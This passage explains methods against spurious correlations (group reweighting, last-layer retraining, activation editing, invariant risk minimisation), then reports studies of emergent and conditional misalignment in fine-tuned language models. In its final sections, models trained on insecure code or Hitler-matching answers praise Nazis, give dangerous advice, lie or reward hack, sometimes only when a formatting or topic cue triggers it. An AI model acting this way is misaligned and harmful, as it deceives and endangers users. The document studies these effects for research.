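If the first network has learned only the background, it misclassifies exactly the 240 minority images in Waterbirds. Setting λ to 19 then gives those images about the same total weight as the rest. Liu and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, somewhat below those of group DRO. They still needed group labels on a validation set to choose λ and how long to train the first network.

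JTT assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this "tenuous", though their own theorem supports it for the XOR problem. The assumption failed in Qiu and colleagues' staircase tasks, where the network learned both features together. Even when it holds, mislabelled photographs are a problem because the first network gets them wrong too, so JTT multiplies their influence.

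### Deep Feature Reweighting

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in 2022. An engineer trains a network by ERM, then refits only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group, ideally images the network has not trained on. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO, but needed group labels for far fewer images.

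The refitted layer is in effect a probe for the label, trained on balanced data. DFR therefore assumes that the core feature can be decoded from the preceding layer, and that ERM merely gave this feature too little weight. This was true of the networks that Vasudeva and colleagues trained on digits joined to vehicles.

Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have kept the core feature, which is unlikely to be true everywhere. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data, and found that every part of the network contributes to shortcut learning. The shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while the deep layers mostly lose the core one. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scored individual neurons in convolutional networks and vision transformers by how much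 they depend on spurious features. It found that the networks only partly separate these features from the others, to a degree that varies with the architecture, and concluded that the assumptions behind existing corrections are incomplete.

### Removing the feature from the activations

If a network does keep the two features apart, an engineer can remove the spurious one directly. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) looks for a direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature, using examples with and without the feature that share a label. It then replaces each activation a with

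a − v(v · a) + v(v · z),

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of examples without the feature. Every example ends up with the same amount of it.

In the linear model trained on the lake duck alone, v is the background input. If the fixed value is 0, the score of the duck in a wood changes from −15/17 to 1/17, which has the right sign. If the fixed value is −4, the value for a land background, every score is negative and the later layers need refitting. The method also damages the core feature if v overlaps with it.

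Single neurons often respond to several features at once, so switching off the ones that respond to the background may also remove information about the bird. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues first separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations through a larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. They then correlate each unit with the presence of the spurious feature, set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero, and convert the result back into ordinary activations, without changing the classifier.

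They compared this with DFR on Waterbirds and on pictures of skin tumours. In the tumour data, half of the benign cases show a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

| | No correction | DFR, 25 | Muted units, 25 | DFR, 200 | Muted units, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tumours | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
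| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, tumours | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

Muting helped most when labels were scarce and the network was ResNet-50. With that network, it worked almost as well when all the labelled images came from one class, such as benign tumours with and without bandages. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting did worse than DFR at every number of labels, and with 200 labels subsampling beat both, at 72.1%. AlexNet may not separate the background from the bird well enough for muting to work well. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so differences of a few points mean little.

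### A comparison with eight minority images

Most of these figures come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of minority images. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections with far fewer. Delzer and Bender used five image datasets, four of them in two versions. Each of those eight versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and less skewed. They trained one ResNet-18 by ERM on each of the eight versions and on the follicle dataset, and applied every correction to that network.

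RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction v as P-ClArC, then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how fast the output changes along v. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes new training examples by using an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. For example, changing the background of a duck on a lake to trees would produce a picture of a duck in a wood, labelled "waterbird".

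Averaging Delzer and Bender's results over the nine datasets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them, gives these accuracies:

| Correction | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of a dataset of tissue samples from two hospitals, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

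The comparison tested DFR and group DRO under less favourable conditions than usual. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted DFR's last layer on images from the original training set, usually only 32. The network had typically already memorised all 32, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still misclassified some, DFR raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO also started from a trained network with little remaining loss, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on the task.

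Unlike the other methods, however, CFKD had help from a teacher network. This network was trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert, and judged four altered versions of every image. A person would have to make about 4,000 such judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent replication would be useful.

Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR did badly on the simplest dataset, where the label is the brightness of a small square, because retraining the last layer may not be enough for such simple features. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer in their experiments, and it reached 94.5% on one version of that dataset, compared with 52.1% for DFR. The earlier layers must therefore have represented the square's brightness well enough, as DFR assumes, and DFR did badly because it lacked suitable data.

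### Missing and wrong group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated their tests with group labels inferred with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy makes a heat map of the regions that influenced the network's answer. It then clusters similar heat maps, which should separate the images on which the network used the spurious feature from the rest.

SpRAy worked well only for the dataset of squares. In a dataset of faces where the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that actually had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Where the spurious feature was gender, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable labels, and the clusters often followed the background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for, and someone who didn't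 would probably do worse.

Wrong group labels usually weakened the corrections. On the follicles, using inferred labels lowered the group average from 82.7% to 76.1% for DFR, from 79.2% to 73.5% for group DRO, and from 79.8% to 68.8% for RR-ClArC. This left RR-ClArC worse than no correction. CFKD was unaffected because it uses no group labels.

Imperfect group labels reduce accuracy less when there are plenty of examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Another option is to label the groups in a small part of the data and train a model to predict them for the rest. Ye and colleagues' method, Spread Spurious Attribute, does this and then uses the predicted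 labels to minimise the worst group's loss.

### Choosing the settings

Even a method that trains without group labels usually needs them to choose its settings, such as the length of training or the strength of a penalty. If a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose there are two such groups, and an engineer tries 20 settings, each producing a model that is right half the time on both groups. Each model has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one model does so and that the engineer mistakes it for a success.

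Delzer and Bender encountered this problem repeatedly. When they used P-ClArC on one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest with the projection in layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it in layer 6. On the watermarked faces, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with inaccurate group labels from SpRAy. Inaccurate labels are unlikely to be better for training, so the difference probably came from which model happened to score best on the validation images.

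The published results on Waterbirds avoid this difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, so they were able to place half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set. They warned that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set, as it normally is when an engineer sets aside part of the available data.

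## Invariance across environments as a test of relevance

Balancing groups requires someone to name the spurious feature, or at least to guess in which examples it fails to predict the label. A hospital that collects X-rays may be unable to do either, but it usually knows where each image came from. Invariance methods need only this record. They treat each source as an environment and keep the features whose link to the label is the same in all of them.

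Suppose a program has to predict the damage to patients' lungs, Y, from their past exposure to smoke, X₁, and the amount of oxygen that doctors are giving them, X₂. Smoke causes damage, and doctors give more oxygen to patients with more damage:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

At hospital A, exposure and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Patients at hospital B differ more in their exposure, which has a variance of 4. Doctors at hospital C are less consistent, so the noise term for oxygen has a variance of 4. The table gives the coefficients of the best linear prediction of damage.

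| Inputs used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxygen | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Exposure and oxygen | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

Only the prediction from exposure alone is the same everywhere. Concluding from this that exposure is the core feature takes four premises:

1. The mechanism that produces the label stays fixed when other things change.
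2. The environments differ in those other things, and not in the mechanism.
3. They differ enough to break every spurious link.
4. Each environment supplies enough data to show the breaks.

### Where the premises fail

Testing whether a feature gives the same prediction in every environment is reliable only if the features cause the label. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on the lung, not the reverse, so the test can reject the patch, a good sign of disease, just because hospitals have different rates of pneumonia. Resampling the patients so that half of them have pneumonia at each hospital would fix this, since a patient with the patch would then have a 90% chance of pneumonia at every hospital.

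Whether an image causes its label isn't always obvious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that in most image classification the picture causes the label, because a person looks at the picture and writes the label down. This is true of the bird photographs labelled by the ornithologist, but not of an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result, because the tumour causes both the image and the label.

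The test can also reject a true cause if the mechanism linking it to the label changes between environments. For example, if doctors at hospital B had a drug that made smoke less harmful, the coefficient of exposure would be lower there. Varying noise is a milder problem. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in the label to differ between environments as long as the average label for given causes stays the same, but other methods don't allow this.

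The second premise fails when the environments are not really different. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, came from different writers, but its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroyed the information about what is stable across writers. Splitting a shuffled dataset at random does not recover it. Splitting it by something the label affects is worse. For example, nearly all patients in intensive care have severe damage, so exposure predicts damage much less well there than among other patients.

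Hospitals A and B show how the third premise fails. Although they differ, exposure and oxygen together give the same prediction at both, so their data gives no reason to avoid using oxygen. The link fails only at hospital C. A real example is the link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs, which holds at every hospital.

With few patients, chance could make the coefficients for oxygen falsely appear the same at the three hospitals, or make the coefficients for exposure falsely appear different.

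### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument into a statistical procedure:

1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, and predict the label from it by regression.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
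3. Report only the inputs that all the surviving subsets have in common.

With data from hospitals A and B, exposure alone and exposure with oxygen both pass the invariance test. Exposure is the only feature in both subsets, so the procedure correctly reports it, even though the data from these hospitals cannot rule out oxygen.

If the premise about the mechanism holds, the set of true causes passes the test with a probability of at least 1 − α. The procedure reports only inputs that belong to every set that passes, so whenever the set of true causes passes, every reported input is a true cause. The probability of reporting a false cause is therefore at most α. This guarantee holds even if the environments hardly differ, but the procedure then loses its ability to identify causes. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the procedure reports no causes.

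The method can also miss causes when their effects cancel. In one of Peters and colleagues' examples, the label is X₂ + X₃ plus noise, and X₃ is −X₂ plus its own noise. If one experiment holds X₂ at its average and another holds X₃ at its average, the label can have the same distribution in both experiments and in the undisturbed data. The empty set of inputs then passes the invariance test, so the method selects neither input, although both are causes.

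Peters and colleagues compared the procedure with six other methods on simulated data from 100 settings. The procedure kept the rate of false reports at or below 5%, while the rate for every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. Because of this caution, it was the best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method called LiNGAM.

Researchers also applied the invariance test to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the altered strains than in the ordinary samples, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Once the regression included another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. When the researchers looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the strain without that gene, because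 deleting a gene changes the mechanism that determines its activity. If researchers don't know where such changes occurred, they can accept any subset of predictors that is stable in all but a few environments. More subsets then pass the test, so the procedure identifies fewer causes.

Engineers can't use this procedure on photographs for two reasons. First, the number of subsets doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Second, no subset of pixels causes the label "waterbird", which depends on shapes that can appear anywhere in the picture.

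### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns the features instead of choosing among given ones. Arjovsky and colleagues split the network into a representation Φ, which computes features from the image, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the goal is to choose Φ and w to minimise

Σ R_e(w∘Φ), on condition that w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e.

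The condition requires the same classifier to be best in every environment. A representation that contains the background would fail if the best classifier gave the background more weight at one lake than at another. Finding a representation that meets the condition is a bilevel problem, because each environment adds a minimisation of its own, and it is very hard to solve when the model is a neural network.

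The practical version lets Φ produce the final score and multiplies it by a dummy classifier, the fixed number w = 1. It minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ(slope of R_e(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

If the slope is positive in some environment, scaling the score down slightly would reduce the loss there, so 1 is not the best multiplier. If the slope is zero in every environment, a small change in scale would not reduce the loss in any of them. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed w because training could otherwise shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

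Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the slopes with a simpler quantity, the variance of the losses R_e. It adds λ times this variance to the objective, so it favours predictors that do equally well in every environment.

The two penalties can select different features. Suppose, as in an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, that exposure and the noise in lung damage both have a variance of 10 at one hospital and 20 at another, while the noise in oxygen has a variance of 1 at both. Predicting damage from exposure gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while predicting that damage equals oxygen gives 1 at both. Risk extrapolation would select oxygen, because its loss is lower and does not vary between hospitals. Invariant causal prediction would also reject exposure, because its errors are more spread out at one hospital. IRM's penalty is zero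 for exposure and positive for oxygen, so with a large enough λ, IRM selects exposure, the true cause.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which has since become a standard benchmark. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of these labels to get the final labels. They coloured each digit red or green, with the colour matching the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. These are the same percentages as in world A of the earlier two-world example.

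As in the earlier example, a rule that uses colour is right on 85% of the training images, compared with 75% for a rule that uses shape, but the colour rule is right on only 10% of the test images. To see what the penalties do, suppose the colour rule gives a probability of 0.85 to the label colour indicates, and the shape rule gives 0.75 to the label shape indicates.

| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
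|---|---|---|
| Loss where colour agrees in 80% of cases | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Loss where colour agrees in 90% of cases | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| IRM slopes in the two environments | 0.087 and −0.087 | 0 and 0 |
| Variance of the losses | 0.0075 | 0 |

The colour rule is too confident in one environment and not confident enough in the other. This raises both penalties, but they are still small compared with the difference in loss between the colour and shape rules. With the losses summed over the two environments, the shape rule has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 19 in IRM, or 37 in risk extrapolation.

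Minimising the loss of the worst environment would not help, because the colour rule has the lower loss in both environments. Group DRO succeeded on Waterbirds because its groups included the pictures in which the background was misleading. Here, colour has the advantage overall in every training environment, and the only evidence against it is that the size of this advantage varies.

Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

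| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on the training images, so the ERM network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM removed most of the reliance on colour but did slightly worse than a network trained without colour. This is a success, but the dataset suits the method. It has one spurious feature, the engineers knew the environments exactly, and the dataset was built so that the same mechanism produced the label in every environment.

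The 25% noise is also essential to the example. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analysed ERM with a linear model that receives one core and one spurious feature, each +1 or −1. If a feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, its correlation with the label is 2p − 1. When the core feature is always right, ERM with a penalty on large weights gives some weight to the spurious feature, but never enough to change a prediction. When the core feature is noisy, ERM switches entirely to the spurious feature as soon as that feature's average correlation in training exceeds the core feature's. In Colored MNIST it does, with a correlation of 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for shape.

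Whether the switch does harm depends on where people use the model. Li shows that, in a new environment, the model's error rate exceeds the core rule's by half the difference between the core feature's correlation and the spurious feature's. For the test images of Colored MNIST, this is (0.5 − (−0.8))/2, or 65 percentage points. If colour's correlation were 0.6 instead, the same model would do better than one based on shape.

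More data of the same kind makes ERM more likely to pick the spurious rule. When ERM chooses between the two rules using n training examples, it picks the spurious one with probability at least 1 − e^(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is the difference between the correlations. With Δ = 0.2, this lower bound is 39% for 100 examples and 99% for 1,000. Li's model gives both features the same size, so it leaves out availability. Shah and colleagues' networks neglected complex features even when those features were perfectly reliable.

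### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough for one spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out what happens when there are more spurious features. In their model, the label produces both the core features and d spurious ones. All the features are normally distributed, and only the means and variances of the spurious ones differ between environments. The proportion of each label is the same in every environment, which avoids the problem with the cloudy patch. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so their results concern the objective itself and not sampling error.

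If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features, because several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. For example, the background and the photographer's signature could both be spurious features in photographs of birds, each with a variance of 1 within each kind of bird. The table gives their averages for waterbirds, and the averages for landbirds have the opposite sign.

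| | Background | Signature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lake | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second lake | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New lake | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each spurious feature's link to the label changes between the first two lakes, but their sum has the same link to the label at both. A rule based on the sum is right 98% of the time at each lake. If the bird feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, a rule based on it is right only 84% of the time. IRM would therefore use the sum, which is right 8% of the time at the new lake. Adding the new lake to the training data would give three environments for two spurious features and show that the sum's link to the label also changes.

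This is a serious limit, because real images probably have far more spurious features than any dataset has environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a guarantee that requires more environments as the number of inputs grows, but they noted that two were often enough in experiments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result for nonlinear networks. There is a predictor that nearly minimises IRM's practical objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data, but gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious links are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This predictor resembles the grue-like rule that uses the bird at the places the photographer visited and the background everywhere else. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a predictor,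 only that one exists. The same results apply to risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM.

Lin and colleagues' two worlds showed why all these methods also need to know which environment each example came from.

### A zero penalty for the wrong predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could still have both a low loss and a low penalty. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) examined this gap between the practical penalty and true invariance in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* A small change to Colored MNIST is enough to show the gap.

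Reduce the label noise from 25% to 10%, write the shape z, the colour s and the label y as +1 or −1, and measure the loss by squared error. The best rule based on shape alone is 0.8z, with an error of 0.36. Now consider

f = 0.625z + 0.331s.

The slope in IRM's penalty is proportional to the average of f² minus the average of fy. If ρ is the correlation between colour and label, both averages equal 0.5 + 0.331ρ, so the slope is zero for every ρ. The penalty is therefore zero in the two training environments and would stay zero with any number of added environments that differ only in ρ.

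This predictor has an average training error of 0.27, so IRM prefers it to the shape rule however large λ is. But f is not invariant, because when shape and colour disagree, the label follows the shape in 69% of cases in one training environment and 50% in the other. In the test environment, f has an error of 0.76, more than twice that of the shape rule. It still classifies correctly as often as the shape rule, because 0.625 is greater than 0.331 and so its sign always follows the shape, but its confidence depends on the colour.

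The practical penalty misses the problem because it checks only whether rescaling all the scores together would help, while the full condition compares the average label at each score across environments. With the original 25% noise, no linear combination of shape and colour passes the penalty but fails the full condition, so the published test could not have revealed this kind of failure.

### Penalty strength and sample size

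Even when a penalty does point away from the spurious feature, an engineer has to choose its strength. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, used a theory from physics, Landau's account of phase transitions, to predict how each feature's weight changes as the penalty grows. In their simplest model, a feature's weight is the product of two parameters, and after training its size is

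[a − √(μ(μ + λ₂g))] / (m + λ₄g),

or zero if the top line is negative. Here a is the strength of the feature's link to the label, g is how much the feature varies between environments, μ is the strength of weight decay, and m describes the curvature of the loss. The constants λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two kinds of penalty.

With μ = 0.1 and m = 1, a spurious feature with a = 0.7 and g = 1 has a weight of 0.6 when there is no penalty. Raising λ₂ to 4.8 reduces the weight to zero, while raising λ₄ to 4.8 reduces it to about 0.1, and no finite λ₄ brings it to zero. Wang and colleagues found that IRM and risk extrapolation mainly act like λ₄, so they shrink a spurious feature without eliminating it. IRM's effect can also reverse as the penalty grows, and then drop sharply.

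Methods that match the average of each feature across environments act more like λ₂, and may eliminate the wrong feature. If patients at one hospital had a higher average exposure to smoke, these methods would penalise exposure even though its effect on the lungs was the same at every hospital.

The formula also shows how small samples can cause a penalty to remove a core feature. A core feature should have a g of zero, but chance differences between samples make it look unstable. With a = 0.5 and an apparent g of 0.01, it survives until λ₂ reaches 240, which leaves a wide range of penalty strengths that remove only the spurious feature. With an apparent g of 0.2, it disappears at 12. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where the penalties damaged stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The broad patterns they predicted also appeared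 in small ReLU networks. However, their theory assumes that the features are already separate, and their best results came from penalties that used the true values of g, which a finite set of environments doesn't determine without further assumptions.

Attempts to calculate how many examples each environment needs have so far failed. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof wrongly assumes that a single classifier fitted to all the environments has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each. The single classifier's average loss is at least as high, because each separate classifier has the lowest possible loss in its own environment.

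A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), claims that strong regularisation can make up for a shortage of examples. Its main bound multiplies the size of a deviation by the total number of examples on only one side of an inequality, so the bound doesn't support the claim either.

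## Properties shared by every fine-tuning example

Group balancing needs some examples in which the spurious feature appears without its usual label, and invariance methods need data sources across which the feature's link to the label varies. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which may have neither. Often one team writes the whole dataset from one set of instructions, so every answer may share an incidental property, such as a tone, a political slant or a persona (the kind of character the answers seem to come from).

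A property shared by all the training inputs doesn't help a classifier tell the labels apart. A language model is different because its training targets are whole texts. If every target is in French, producing French lowers the loss on every example, whatever the examples were meant to teach. The data are consistent both with using French only for prompts like these and with using it for all prompts.

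Suppose a model answers in French with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))), where x is 1 for prompts like those in the fine-tuning data and 0 for unrelated ones. Before fine-tuning, b is −4 and w is 0, so the model answers in French 2% of the time. Every training example has x = 1, so each step moves b and w by the same amount. When b + w reaches 4, b is 0 and w is 4. The model now answers in French for 98% of prompts like the training ones and 50% of unrelated prompts.

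Adding unrelated prompts with English answers gives the model counterexamples. If training brings the score to −4 on these and 4 on the French examples, b must be −4 and w must be 8. The model then answers unrelated prompts in French 2% of the time, as it did before fine-tuning. But it still answers in French 50% of the time when a prompt half resembles the French examples (x = 0.5).

### Emergent misalignment

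In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%. The original researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training data contained none of these behaviours.

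The measured rate of misalignment depends on whether incoherent answers are counted. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and collected 800 answers to eight questions. They counted 59.1% of the answers as misaligned, but only 4.0% after removing incoherent ones. At most 32 answers were therefore both coherent and misaligned, so more than nine-tenths of the answers first counted as misaligned were incoherent.

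Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | User's request | Answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The insecure and educational datasets have the same answers, so the code alone cannot explain the difference between the models trained on them. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request provides an innocent reason for the flaws. Someone who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, and the model may have generalised from that persona.

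Gilligan-Lee and colleagues express the idea as a sum over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt).

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a malicious persona on unrelated prompts from 0.1% to 10%, and this persona gives harmful answers half the time. Harmful answers then rise from 0.05% to 5% of responses, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subjects of those prompts. The persona's correlation with the coding task is spurious because it comes from how someone assembled the dataset.

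### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's earlier safety training, an explanation that does not require a persona. But fine-tuning on the secure and educational datasets did not have the same effect, so any erosion must depend on what the answers contain and what the users asked for.

The models may have learned to do harm because insecure code is harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions, while one trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still detected malign intent in the data. That is possible, but the explanation is hard to refute if even a harmless taste can count as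 a sign of malign intent. Alternatively, the insecure code and the unpopular tastes may both move the model away from its usual assistant persona, towards personas that behave worse on average.

The best evidence for the persona explanation comes from a later experiment by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalisation". They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues requested that format from such models, 31% of the answers to a question about the model's name contained "Hitler", and 11% of the answers to the usual open questions were misaligned. Without the format, the models behaved normally. A taste for Wagner is harmless, so the misaligned answers are hard to explain except through the person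 all 90 answers describe.

### Naming the property in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted property. Engineers put the instruction in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, and leave it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to respond in Spanish. Afterwards, 35% of the model's answers were in English in all capitals under one neutral system prompt and 75% under another, although no training answer was in English. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, at least 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

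The French example shows how this can work. Let the score be b + wx + vp, where p is 1 if the instruction is present. If the instruction alone raises the score on the training prompts from −4 to 4, there is nothing left to learn, and b stays at −4. If it raises the score only to 0, training adds the other 4, divided equally between b, w and v. Without the instruction, the model then uses French for 6% of unrelated prompts, compared with 50% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found a corresponding pattern in real models, where prompts that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training suppressed it better afterwards.

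Tan and colleagues found that one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, unpopular tastes and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models still wrote insecure code, as they had been trained to. For insecure code, a longer instruction telling the model that its code often has a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded version that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning mattered, not just the extra text. In another test, "You are Alice" prevented German from spreading to other personas only if earlier training had taught the model that Alice speaks German.

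Meaning doesn't explain every case. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on about 30,000 of those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase, but one to love birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude.

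### Misalignment that returns with a cue

An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger. When the instruction raised the score only to 0, its weight v grew from 4 to 5.33 during training. After training, an instruction that half resembles it produces French for 50% of unrelated prompts, up from 12%.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers after applying several supposed remedies, and they call the result conditional misalignment. In one experiment they trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and in another they trained on the code first and the conversations afterwards. The trigger in both was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

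| Fine-tuning | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, educational data (cue: an educational request) | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that used fish contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, as were 8.7% of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. All of these models were trained on counterexamples. The safe recipes taught this model when to behave normally, as the English answers did in the French example.

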